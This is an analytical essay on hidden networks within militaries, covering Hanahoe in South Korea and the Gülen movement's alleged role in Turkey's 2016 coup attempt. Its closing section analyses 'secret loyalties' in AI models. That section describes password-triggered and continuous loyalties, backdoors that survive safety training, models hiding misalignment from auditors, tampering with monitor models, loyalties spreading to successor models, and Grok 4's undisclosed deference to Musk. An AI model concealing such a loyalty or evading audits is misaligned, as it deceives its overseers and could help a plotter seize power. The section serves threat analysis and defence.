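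Kuehn's broader point about a divided army does not depend on the dates, and another study supports it. *Intra-Military Divisions and Democratization in South Korea* argues that years of politicised reshuffling under military rule had eroded the army's cohesion and, with it, the regime's ability to block democracy. The favouritism that built Hanahoe's power also left many officers with no reason to defend the group.

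Kim proceeded in stages. In one round he sacked four generals for their part in the 1979 coup, including Lee Pil-sup, chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, The Independent reported. Officials expected the shake-up to reach 30 more generals and many lower-ranking officers, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), but a presidential spokesman said that no member of the military would face punishment. That made the purge easier to accept, since officers who face only early retirement have less reason to risk a rebellion than those who face prison. By the end of his first year, Kim had removed more than a thousand officers. Some members protested and veterans' organisations issued warnings, but nobody organised resistance. The promise of leniency held until 1995, when prosecutors charged Chun, Roh and fourteen other officers over the coup, the Gwangju massacre and corruption.

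Kim also weakened the posts that had made the network powerful. He cut the number of generals in the military intelligence agency from five to three and moved 47 colonels and over a thousand other staff out of the agency or into retirement. Its commander, who had reported directly to the president, now had to go through the defence ministry. A future faction that captured the agency would therefore control less than Chun had.

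Kim's investigators found little that Kang's had missed twenty years earlier. But this time the names were public, the president owed the group nothing, and hundreds of ambitious officers could expect better careers without it.

### The networks nobody has heard of

All four networks took power, which is the main reason historians know so much about them. Their members wrote memoirs, gave interviews and, in South Korea, stood trial. Failed coup attempts also left ample records, including those by German officers in July 1944 and in Turkey in 2016. A network that never acted is much harder to find. Its members may have quarrelled, retired or lost interest, and they had good reason to keep quiet.

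If Park had lived another ten years, or if Chun had accepted his transfer, Hanahoe could easily have remained a clique that helped its members get promoted, and it might now be forgotten.

Governments largely write the records of plots that the authorities caught. Historians know about Won Chung-yeon, an army colonel, because the state arrested him. During Park's presidency a court sentenced him to death for planning a coup. Kim reports in *Former Army Colonel Won Chung-yeon, accused of plotting to overthrow ex-President Park* that after Won's son sought a retrial, the Supreme Court upheld a reduced sentence of fifteen years for the same conduct.

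Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases, because the number of networks that officers started is unknown. It is just as hard to generalise from how long the known networks stayed hidden. Hanahoe lasted sixteen years before its coup, but it had a president's protection, and an unprotected network might have lasted far less time.

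## The Gülen movement and the Turkish coup attempt of 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of Turkey's armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher who had lived in the United States since 1999. Hanahoe and the Free Officers were small groups of soldiers, but Gülen led a civilian religious movement whose followers ran schools, businesses and newspapers. If the government is right, a hidden part of that movement spent thirty years placing officers who would act on a single order. The coup failed, so there are no memoirs by victorious plotters. Much of the evidence comes from the Turkish state, which had been fighting the movement for years, and much of the rest comes from the movement itself, which had long been secretive.

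### Schools, student houses and "imams"

Gülen was a state-employed imam in Izmir when he began to attract a following in the late 1960s. According to Tee's *The Gülen Movement*, he and his early followers ran summer revision camps for school and university students. He wanted to educate a "golden generation" that knew modern science as well as Islam. The movement opened dormitories and cram schools in other cities in the 1970s and private schools in the 1980s. It later acquired a bank and a media group, and by 2013 it was active in about 160 countries. Tee estimates very roughly that Gülen had between 500,000 and two million close affiliates in Turkey before 2016.

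Teachers and older students did most of the recruiting outside class. In student houses, a mentor known as an "elder brother" led prayers, played recordings of Gülen's sermons, and helped recruits study and later find jobs. Sympathisers outside this committed core gave money or attended readings. A much larger group were parents at the movement's schools or customers of its bank, and some of them may not have known that Gülen had any connection with either. Tee describes a strict chain of command under Gülen, but thinks the loyal teachers at the bottom probably knew nothing of the movement's political ambitions.

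The journalist Aslı Aydıntaşbaş describes the movement's confidential side in a 2016 essay for the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Each Turkish province had an "imam", its most senior follower, and so did each state institution. The imam for the police or the air force could be a civilian who did not work there. A senior police officer would report to his imam on what was happening in the force and sometimes receive instructions. Members in the military reportedly did not know their elder brother's real name.

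Some of this secrecy has an innocent explanation. Turkey banned religious orders in 1925, and its officer corps saw itself as the guardian of a secular state. In *Damaging Democracy*, the historian Michael Reynolds explains that an officer who never drank alcohol attracted suspicion, and that a wife who started wearing a headscarf would end her husband's career. So a devout man who wanted to be an officer had to hide his beliefs whether or not he belonged to a network.

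But there are early signs of an organised effort. In 1986 the military expelled 66 cadets, aged 14 to 16, from three of its high schools on suspicion of following Gülen. According to Reynolds, their mentors had told them to pray only with their eyes and to reveal nothing until they became staff officers, and had said, "We will take Turkey in the 2000s". The police were easier to enter than the military, and he thinks the movement was successfully placing members there by the late 1980s or early 1990s.

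In 1999 a video surfaced in which Gülen told followers to "move in the arteries of the system without anyone noticing your existence" until they had reached every centre of power. He said that acting too soon would be like breaking an egg before it was ready to hatch. His supporters said someone had doctored the recording, but did not explain how they knew. Turkish prosecutors indicted him, and a court acquitted him in 2006, under a friendlier government.

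### Leaked examinations

More than 800,000 people took Turkey's civil service examination in 2010, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *32 arrested in exam cheating case*. Nobody had ever answered all 120 questions in the education section correctly before that year, when 350 people did, according to a prosecutors' statement quoted in Daily Sabah's *Gülen primary suspect in cheating scandal in which dozens taken into custody* (2015). The examination board annulled the results. Prosecutors concluded from confessions and technical reports that someone had obtained the questions, including those in the general sections, at least 12 days early. They were investigating about 2,600 suspects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Prosecutors confirm fraud in the 2010 public personnel test*.

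It is hard to explain 350 perfect scores without a leak. The evidence about who benefited is weaker, because much of it comes from prosecutors who worked on the case after the government had turned against Gülen. The original inquiry reportedly questioned none of the 350. A new prosecutor then found that all of them worked as teachers in the movement's schools, according to Daily Sabah's *New probe into civil servant exam* (2014). But a year later, the same pro-government newspaper reported only that many of them had links to the movement. Benli's *Gülen ‘first recipient’ of leaked Turkish civil servant exam questions* reports that prosecutors also claimed to have traced the questions to Gülen's internet address. If true, this would make him personally responsible, but it is the least well supported of the claims.

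An indictment against a former head of the examination board alleged exam leaks from 2010 to 2015, according to Duvar English's *Indictment suggests former ÖSYM leader hired Gülenists to copy and distribute exam*. In February 2019, police detained more than 600 people over a test that officers took in 2010 to become deputy inspectors, according to DW's *Turkey arrests Gulen supporters over police exam* (2019). Kandiyoti (2018), in *The mutation of the Turkish state*, is critical of Erdoğan's government but accepts that members of the movement received the civil service questions in 2010. She also mentions similar allegations about military colleges and later testimony that the practice was much older.

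### An alliance with the government

Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP), which has Islamist roots, came to power in 2002. Kandiyoti explains that it had few technically trained people of its own and could recruit graduates of Gülen's schools. *Understanding the July 2016 Military Coup* (Kardas and Balci, 2019) dates the real alliance later, to 2007 and 2008, and says the two sides distrusted each other until then. In April 2007 the military publicly opposed the AKP's candidate for president, whose wife wore a headscarf. The AKP won the election that followed by a wide margin but decided that votes alone would not protect it from the secular establishment, so it let Gülen's followers take over much of the police and judiciary.

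Turkey's interior minister later said that more than 70 of the 81 provincial police chiefs in 2013 had been Gülen sympathisers. He gave that figure a month after the coup attempt, when officials were inclined to overestimate the movement's presence. But the government's alliance with the movement is not in doubt. In 2010 Erdoğan, then prime minister, and President Abdullah Gül had the movement removed from the state's list of national security threats.

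### Trials that emptied the senior ranks

From 2007, followers of Gülen in the police and prosecution service investigated a supposed secret network called Ergenekon, which they accused of planning to bring down the government. A second case, Sledgehammer, began in 2010 and concerned an alleged coup plot from several years earlier. The defendants in the two cases included hundreds of military officers, along with journalists, academics and opposition politicians.

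Much of the evidence was forged. The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik and his wife, Pınar Doğan, whose father was a leading defendant, were among the first to point this out, and independent forensic experts later confirmed it. Some documents named organisations that did not exist when the documents were supposedly written, and others used fonts that Microsoft designed years later. The courts still convicted more than 500 people, by Reynolds's count. Tee notes that the defendants were later exonerated and released, but by then other officers had taken their posts.

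Kandiyoti writes that Gülenist officers filled these vacancies and then appeared in front-line positions on 15 July. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations essay, the generals who joined the coup attempt came overwhelmingly from those promoted after the Sledgehammer arrests. This is weaker evidence that they belonged to the movement than it may seem, because so many senior officers had been removed that a large share of the generals serving in 2016 must have owed their promotion to the trials, whatever their beliefs. Still, the trials could have helped a network inside the army by giving its members commands they would otherwise have waited years for.

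Police arrested critics of the movement in this period. Hanefi Avcı, a police chief and a conservative Muslim, published a book in 2010 about its power within the police. Officers arrested him that year on a charge of belonging to an obscure left-wing terrorist group, and he spent five years in jail. The journalist Ahmet Şık was finishing a book on the same subject when police arrested him and confiscated the draft.

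After about 2008, members of the movement used their control in the police and the courts repeatedly and in public view, although nobody could prove who was giving the instructions. The movement's officers in the armed forces stayed hidden for much longer. Only that part of the network could fit the pattern of long concealment followed by sudden use.

### The break with Erdoğan

Once the secular officers had lost, the allies began to compete. Erdoğan left dozens of Gülen's followers off the AKP's list of candidates in 2011. In February 2012 a prosecutor summoned Hakan Fidan, the head of Turkey's intelligence agency, for questioning about secret peace talks with the Kurdistan Workers' Party, an armed group. Erdoğan had personally chosen Fidan and ordered the talks. He stopped the investigation with emergency legislation and then threatened to close Turkey's private exam-preparation schools,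 which gave the movement money and recruits.

On 17 December 2013 police arrested 24 men on corruption charges, including the sons of three ministers. A second investigation a week later implicated Erdoğan's son. Anonymous accounts published recordings of phone calls in which Erdoğan seemed to tell his son to move large sums of cash out of the house. Erdoğan called them fake. Tee says the movement had obtained the recordings through illegal wiretaps and clearly meant to destabilise the government. The European Council on Foreign Relations essay gives the same motive but adds that investigators had caught the ministers red-handed.

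These cases exposed the network in the police and judiciary, and Erdoğan dismissed or reassigned hundreds of officers, prosecutors and judges. His government designated the movement a terrorist organisation and seized its companies and, in March 2016, its main newspaper, *Zaman*. Kardas and Balci observe that the armed forces were the only part of the state where Gülenists still held their posts.

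Every August, Turkey's Supreme Military Council decides which officers to promote and which to expel. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations essay, Turkish intelligence had prepared lists of officers for the 2016 meeting at Erdoğan's request. Reynolds refers more cautiously to credible rumours of such a purge, and thinks they probably prompted the coup attempt. Suspected officers had a few weeks left in command of troops. Egypt's Free Officers had similarly hurried their coup because of King Farouk's list of names.

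### The night of 15 July

The plotters had intended to begin at three in the morning. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations essay, Turkish intelligence noticed unusual activity among military cadets on the afternoon of 15 July, and the plotters panicked and moved the start forward to nine in the evening. Reynolds puts the first moves just after ten, but most of the country was still awake at either time.

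Tanks and infantry took up positions on key bridges in Istanbul. Soldiers seized the state television channel and took the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, hostage in Ankara. Jets and helicopters attacked parliament and the headquarters of the police, the special operations command and the intelligence agency. A special unit went to the resort of Marmaris to capture or kill Erdoğan but failed.

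Kardas and Balci put the rebel force at 8,651 soldiers, 35 jets, 37 helicopters, 246 tanks and three ships, a small part of one of NATO's largest armies. They also count 171 of the 358 generals and admirals among those involved. The first figure is close to the number the military later expelled, so it may include suspects who did nothing that night.

The personal aides of Akar and of all the force commanders took part in the coup attempt, as did five of the six military liaison officers attached to the presidency. Those officers tried to find out where Erdoğan was, but his staff became suspicious of their questions.

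The attempt was failing within hours. Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım went on television just over an hour after it began and promised resistance. Akar refused to support the plotters, which Reynolds considers crucial because it denied them the passive consent of the rest of the army. At about half past midnight, Erdoğan appeared on live television through a mobile phone and called people into the streets. The state's religious authority told its 110,000 imams to rally people from the minarets. Tens of thousands came out, and loyal police and soldiers fought back.

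Secrecy may have contributed to the coup attempt's failure. Government sources told the European Council on Foreign Relations that civilians had coordinated the different units, because Gülenist officers did not necessarily know one another. If the sources are right, this arrangement helped hide the network for years but left the units unable to communicate with each other once the civilians were no longer available.

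The current official toll is 253 dead and more than 2,700 injured, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye marks 10th anniversary of 2016 coup attempt* (2026). Reynolds cites an early count of 272 dead, including 34 rebels and 171 civilians.

### Who was responsible?

The Turkish state holds that Gülen ordered the coup attempt and that his organisation carried it out. The Turkish presidency set out this case in a white paper, *15 July Coup Attempt and the Parallel State Structure* (Mert, 2016). *Gülenist infiltration of Turkish military*, from the pro-government think tank SETA, gives a fuller version based on four years of indictments and court judgments. It describes cells of one or a few soldiers, each attached to a civilian "secret imam". Above the imams was Adil Öksüz, a theology lecturer responsible for the movement's members in the armed forces, and above him was Gülen. Even a general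 waited for orders from his imam, who might be a schoolteacher, before acting. According to this account, meetings to plan the coup began in November 2015, and Öksüz activated the cells on Gülen's instructions.

Gülen always denied this. He said that any follower who had acted illegally had betrayed his teachings, which left open the possibility that some had. The United States never extradited him, and he died in 2024. Two representatives of the movement, Yüksel Alp Aslandoğan and Özcan Keleş, answered questions from British members of parliament in November 2016, according to the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016).

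The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee was not persuaded that the Gülen movement was open about itself, or that the Turkish government had proved its case against the movement. The committee's *Conclusions and recommendations* (2017) accepted that there was evidence against individual Gülenists, most of it anecdotal or circumstantial, but found it inconclusive about the organisation and its leaders. The committee thought that secularist officers, other opponents of the AKP and people protecting their own positions had probably joined in, and that some lower-ranking soldiers had not realised at first that they were taking part in a coup.

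Gotev, in *UK Clears Gulenists Of Turkey's 'Coup' Accusations*, reported that the committee had refuted Turkey's claim, but a finding of "inconclusive" falls far short of clearing the movement. The committee also wrote only eight months after the coup attempt, when neither government could name anyone a court had convicted. Gotev's article adds that the head of German foreign intelligence saw no evidence of the movement's involvement, and that a leaked document from the European Union's intelligence centre attributed the attempt to a range of Erdoğan's opponents.

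Those two assessments are hard to reconcile with what happened at the air base near Ankara from which the plotters ran the operation. Security forces detained Öksüz, reputedly the movement's imam for the air force, there along with the officers. He had just returned from a two-day trip to the United States. He said he had been looking for land to buy, and a judge soon released him, after which he disappeared. It would be a remarkable coincidence if he had been there that night for that reason. His presence suggests that some of the movement's hidden hierarchy was involved, not just a few officers who admired Gülen.

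The evidence linking Gülen himself to the coup attempt is weaker. Akar told investigators that one of the rebel generals had offered to put him in touch with Gülen, but the public knows of this only through a semi-official news agency. Akar's aide confessed to being a secret follower, but photographs show that the aide had been badly beaten. Rodrik and Reynolds both doubt that Gülen's officers would have attempted a coup without his blessing, mainly because important decisions in the organisation rarely went ahead without it. That inference is reasonable for a strict hierarchy, though it would not satisfy a criminal court. The European Council on Foreign Relations essay is probably closest to the evidence available in 2016. It finds enough evidence to connect Gülen's followers to the coup attempt but little against Gülen himself, and it accepts that generals from outside the movement also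 took part.

### Was a coup always the aim?

The best evidence for a long-standing plan is the 1999 video and what the cadets heard in 1986. SETA adds a speech from June 1980, quoted in indictments, in which Gülen supposedly announced a "break-out operation" that would take 35 to 40 years. The coup attempt came 36 years later, but prosecutors selected the quotation after the attempt, which makes the close match suspicious.

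Even at face value, these statements describe a patient takeover of the state's offices and do not mention armed force. Kardas and Balci say the goal was to control the bureaucracy through gradual, secret infiltration. By 2012 this was working so well that a coup would have been pointless. The movement's members became desperate only after Erdoğan had driven them out of the police and judiciary. Even Reynolds, a harsh critic of Gülen, calls the coup attempt a "last ditch effort" to save what remained of their position in the security services. Tee reports an emerging consensus among scholars that the movement was a religiously inspired organisation that sought worldly power and wealth, rather than the peaceful promoter of dialogue it claimed to be or a revolutionary terrorist group.

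Self-protection does not fully explain the secrecy either. Reynolds points out that after the AKP's victories in 2002 and 2007, pious Turks no longer had to fear the secular authorities, but the movement still refused to discuss its finances or how it made decisions. Most plausibly, its leaders wanted lasting influence over the state and kept their officers hidden to protect it. They may have decided on a coup only months beforehand, but the officers would already have given them latent control, provided enough of them would obey an order to act.

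### Thirty years of suspicion

Turkish officials had warnings about the Gülen movement. After 1986 the military repeatedly expelled suspected Gülenists, which drove the rest further underground. In 2002 the general staff described the movement as an organisation that wanted a religious state. İlker Başbuğ, a former chief of the general staff, told Erdoğan that the movement would eventually come after him. Erdoğan ignored the warning. The movement was supplying him with officials and jailing his opponents, much as Hanahoe had once helped President Park control the South Korean army. The people who gave these warnings were mostly secularists with their own grudges against religious politicians, so the AKP found them easy to dismiss.

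Even a determined government would have had trouble identifying the movement's members, because there was no membership list or initiation and hardly anyone called himself a Gülenist. The army's tests for piety caught devout officers who were hiding only their faith, and missed the movement's recruits who had learned to conceal theirs.

After July 2016 the state went to the other extreme. It treated having an account at the movement's bank or using the messaging application ByLock as grounds for suspicion, in cases that the European Court of Human Rights later criticised. The armed forces scored officers on their supposed links to the movement. According to the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, by January 2017 the government had permanently dismissed almost 100,000 people and suspended at least 30,000 more. Most had worked in education or the civil service, and most lost their jobs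 by decree, without a trial. The government said it had reinstated 31,000 civil servants by March. The committee remarked that, if so, the government had punished 31,000 people without good reason.

The military had expelled 20,077 soldiers by 2020, according to SETA. A group close to the movement says up to 390,000 people have been detained since the coup attempt, according to Demokraatti's *Turkin oppositio on yhä ahtaammalla* (2026). Two days before the tenth anniversary, police detained another 968 people in raids across all 81 provinces, and the authorities said they were still investigating the movement's clandestine networks, according to Xinhua's *Türkiye detains nearly 1000 in nationwide raids for 2016 coup links* (2026).

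## Secret loyalties in AI models

Hanahoe had to recruit its officers a few at a time from each academy class, but a hidden loyalty would only have to be trained into an AI model once to be present in every copy. So far, the deliberate examples in the research literature are models that researchers altered to study the problem.

### When a loyalty acts, and what it does

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as both intentional and undisclosed. The principal can be a state, a company, an executive or any other actor with the resources and motive to compromise a model. An open preference, such as published rules that favour the developer's own interests, does not count because customers and regulators can read it and object.

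Secret loyalties differ in how widely they activate. Some need a narrow trigger, such as a password, while others activate in any interaction that offers a chance to help the principal. They also differ in how much discretion the model has, from taking one action specified in advance to choosing whatever it judges would serve the principal best.

| | When it activates | What it does |
|---|---|---|
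| Fixed-trigger backdoor | When a particular word or signal appears | One action chosen in advance, such as adding a specific flaw to a program |
| Password-activated loyalty | When the password appears | Whatever the model judges would help the principal |
| Continuous loyalty | Whenever the model judges that it has a good opportunity | Whatever the model judges would help the principal |

Kwon (2026), in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, points out that a model with a fixed-trigger backdoor doesn't need to understand anyone's interests, because the attacker has already decided what it will do and when. A continuously loyal model, however, has to know who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, judge whether acting is too risky, and work out what would help. A password-activated model needs the same abilities, but only once it has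 seen the password.

Kwon reserves the term "secret loyalty" for models that pursue a goal, whereas the research agenda also includes fixed backdoors that serve a principal. The definition affects how much researchers seem to know. They have built models near the narrow end, but the agenda leaves open whether anyone could build the broader kinds with current methods.

A secret loyalty that a password activates suits a plotter who wants to prepare for years and then act suddenly, because auditors have no disloyal behaviour to observe until somebody uses the password. But somebody must get the password to the right copies of the model at the right time. A model that is continuously loyal to the plotter doesn't need a password, but it takes a small risk of discovery each time it acts on that loyalty. In both cases, the model must also be able to tell the plotter from an impostor.

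### Deliberate loyalty and accidental misalignment

AI researchers have worried for longer about misalignment than about secret loyalties. A misaligned model has acquired goals that its developers did not intend. It might look like a secretly loyal model in tests, since either could behave well while being watched. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* treats where a hidden goal came from and what the goal is as separate questions, which people often confuse.

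Unlike accidental misalignment, a deliberate loyalty requires a person to interfere with the model's development. That person may leave traces in logs and data, and the threat of losing their career or going to prison may deter them. But they can also learn which tests the company uses and keep revising the model until it passes them.

Unlike a model with some strange aim of its own, a model loyal to a chief executive has a natural ally with money, lawyers and authority over staff. The executive's interests also limit what the model would do on his behalf, because he wants himself and the people he cares about to stay alive. A loyal model is therefore much less likely than a misaligned one to aim for human extinction, but it might still attempt a coup.

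The plotter also needs the model to acquire the particular loyalty he wanted, whereas almost any hidden goal could harm other people. If developers cannot reliably control what their models learn, he probably can't either, and he might hand power to a system that has deceived him as well. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that this risk probably wouldn't deter many people, since some might accept a 90 percent risk of AI takeover for a 10 percent chance of a superintelligence loyal to them.

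### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

The best-known example of undisclosed deference in a widely used model is xAI's Grok 4. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that in July 2025 the model searched for Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, and that xAI called this unintended and attributed it to information the model had about its origins.

That explanation is plausible. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives several reasons why a model might become loyal to its maker by accident. Loyalty to one's creator is a simple goal for a model that knows who made it, and it is common among the people and fictional characters in the model's training data. Training may also have tended to reward answers that suited the chief executive, which the essay suggests could have happened with Grok.

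If xAI is right, the case falls outside the agenda's definition. It still shows that a company can release a model that gives one person's opinions special weight and not tell users. Grok's deference was also easier to spot than a plotter would want, because the model ran a search that other people could notice. If it had learned Musk's opinions during training, it would not have needed to search, and users would have seen only the answer.

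An accidental loyalty is less dangerous than a planted one because there is no plotter behind it. A chief executive who found one would probably report it and have it corrected, although the essay guesses that at least two heads of AI companies would side with the model instead. Accidental loyalties could also protect plotters. If many models turned out to favour their makers slightly, investigators who found another such loyalty could not conclude that anyone had planted it.

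### From one loyal model to a seizure of power

The argument that secret loyalties could help someone take over a state has four premises. A plotter can instil a loyalty in a model. The model can conceal it during testing and everyday use. Once AI systems do most AI research, they can pass the loyalty to more capable successors. And governments and armed forces will give those successors important work.

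A secret loyalty can cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once. The model must have the loyalty its principal intended, be able to hide it from legitimate overseers, and have both the ability and the position to act decisively. The last condition covers two of the premises, since passing a loyalty to successors supplies the ability and government use supplies the position. Each condition is partly met today, but some are much closer to being fully met than others.

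### Can someone instil a loyalty?

Researchers can already train narrow, basic secret loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. People outside a company can sometimes influence its models too. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, got an unauthorised backdoor into R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The backdoor let users bypass the model's safety restrictions, but it was not a secret loyalty because it served no principal.

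Kwon expects that a broad loyalty, one that holds up in unfamiliar situations, would take much more training material than a fixed backdoor, just as any general goal is harder to teach than a reflex. The closest experiment he discusses made models favour the United Kingdom, which they named when asked for their favourite country. That is much simpler than secretly working out how to advance British interests, weighing the risk of discovery, and trying to give the next model the same loyalty.

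Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models were not intelligent enough, aware enough of their own situation or able enough to act independently for such scheming, though they thought models might acquire these abilities soon. That judgement is already becoming outdated. By November 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, described models as increasingly able to recognise tests and to hide misalignment strategically. A secretly loyal model would need the same abilities. It is less certain that a plotter could make a model use them to serve a chosen person, because developers still have no reliable way to give models the goals they intend.

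The first condition is therefore met for a model that takes a specific action for its principal when prompted, but nobody has publicly shown that it is met for a model the principal could trust to plan on their behalf for years.

### Can the loyalty stay hidden?

Research on finding hidden behaviour began with simple triggers. In the 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents", Hubinger and colleagues produced models that behaved helpfully under evaluation but harmfully in certain contexts, such as when their instructions mentioned a particular year (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026). The hidden behaviour survived safety training. Researchers later detected such models with probes, small programs that look for telltale patterns in a model's internal activity.

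Since then, developers of detection tools have tried to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of one such method on a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent, whose trigger was a word related to deployment. The method ranked several similar phrases as the most likely triggers. None of them set off the hidden behaviour, but they would have helped an investigator narrow the search.

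These tools could expose a fixed-trigger backdoor, but Kwon doubts that they would work on a continuous loyalty. Many of them look for an unusually direct link between an input and a response, and a model that decides for itself when to act may have no such link. But if a model considers helping its principal and decides the moment is wrong, that deliberation might show up in its written reasoning or internal activity. Auditors can also test for loyalty to particular people and governments, since the list of plausible principals is finite, although each test takes much more work than trying a trigger.

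*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of auditing methods. The researchers prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not admit to when asked. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty in geopolitics. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

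The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. It did best, at 58 percent, when a second AI model wrote widely varied opening passages for the suspect model to continue. Tools for examining a model's internal workings did worse overall than this method, and one cut the success rate to 22.3 percent. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence, but the investigator ignored it or could not tell it from noise.

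Results varied widely around those averages. On the easiest group of models, the best tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, but on the hardest it gave little advantage over plain conversation. A real plotter would want a model like those in the hardest group. The averages also include behaviours such as flattery, which appear in everyday answers, whereas a geopolitical loyalty may surface only when the conversation turns to the right country. On the other hand, Haiku is a small model, and a company worried about a coup could use a better investigator and allow more than ten guesses.

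Access to the training data seems to help auditors find secret loyalties more than clever questioning does. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game in which auditors had to find a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. They identified it after finding the training data that had implanted it, according to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* discusses a later experiment on narrow loyalties, in which questioning the model from outside mostly failed and improved only somewhat when auditors knew the principal. Checking the training data worked better.

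Data checks are not a guarantee, since in the experiment with the United Kingdom the preference survived even strict filtering of the training data. The checks also require the company to keep a complete record of that data that no insider could alter. According to Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), leading developers probably audit their finished models but neither track all their training data in this way nor reliably prevent someone from substituting a different model for the one they tested.

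In January 2026, Forethought judged that outside testing could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time, but that password-activated loyalties would be very hard for audits to find. The experiment on narrow loyalties supports the second judgement better than the first. Detection could become harder as models grow more capable. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

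Companies can also monitor models in use, and good monitoring might restrict a secretly loyal model to small and subtle actions. But the monitors are usually AI models themselves. Someone with enough access to plant a loyalty in one model might also be able to tamper with the model that monitors it, so the research agenda recommends getting monitors from an independent source.

A narrow loyalty could probably get past auditors who can only question the model. No published experiment has tested whether a broad loyalty could go undetected by auditors with plenty of time and access to the training data and the model's internals.

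### Would it reach the next generation?

A loyalty planted in a model in 2026 would be of little use to a plotter in 2030 if it disappeared when the company replaced the model. Kwon thinks the loyalty would almost always have to be passed on to later models, because a model compromised today is unlikely to still be in use when the stakes are highest.

Developers already use AI models in the stages of development that shape a successor's behaviour. According to Pistillo and colleagues, models write most of the research code, generate and filter training data, grade the new model's answers during training, and help test it. Pistillo and colleagues are concerned with misalignment, and describe a cycle in which each flawed generation passes its flaws to a more capable one. A planted loyalty could spread in the same way. The plotter would need to corrupt only one generation, provided that the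 model kept the loyalty and tried to pass it on.

Forethought thinks such attacks could be catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. From then on, its scenario is much like Project Prometheus, with each loyal model tampering with the development of the next.

The best public evidence on how close AI research is to that point concerns Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Over 11 weeks, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks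 about twice as fast as before.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The size of the acceleration is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 times if the calculation includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

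A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the work of individual researchers. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, which AI assistance does not speed up. For overall progress to double, better methods must therefore be arriving two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have increased by a factor of about four to nine. Cotra then allows for new ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and arrives at a factor of very roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve.

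These figures measure the speed of research, which doesn't show whether humans still lead it or models are building their own successors. For a secret loyalty, speed matters less than how much of the work people still see. If each researcher gets through ten times as much work, each experiment gets about a tenth as much human attention.

Pistillo and colleagues give more direct evidence of this. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time, and Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research, up from less than 1 percent in February. Automated monitors flagged around 100,000 records of agents' work each week, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged records, which is at most about one in a million of all records.

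People still set the general direction of research and approve the release of models. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect to hand these tasks to AI in 2027 or 2028. Until then, a loyal model would have to influence its successors while human managers oversee the work, although those managers increasingly depend on AI summaries of it. A loyalty can spread only through some contact with the training of new models, so defenders at least know which part of the company to watch.

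### Would it reach the people with weapons?

Government use of AI is already extensive. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* notes that leading models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and help select targets in military operations. In a survey cited by Banerjee and Aarne, 64 percent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. The potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, before most of today's models existed.

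Soldiers and officials can use AI systems without being controlled by them. Most of these systems answer questions, analyse information or write programs, and a person then decides what to do. A secretly loyal model could still mislead its users. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that it might consistently underestimate an adversary's strength in intelligence reports or slant the briefings that policymakers receive. That would be valuable to a foreign government, but it would not give anyone command of the troops needed to surround a parliament building.

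The damage a disloyal model could do also depends on how much authority its operators give it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, observes that a hidden disposition may be harmless in a system with no authority to act, and that a model running on an isolated machine cannot contact anyone outside. The same model could do great damage if it had passwords, permission to change files and control of the backups. A military that bought a disloyal model might therefore be in little danger for years, then become vulnerable when it gave the model more authority for unrelated reasons. As of August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public record of an attack that had gone all the way from a dormant implant to coordinated destruction.

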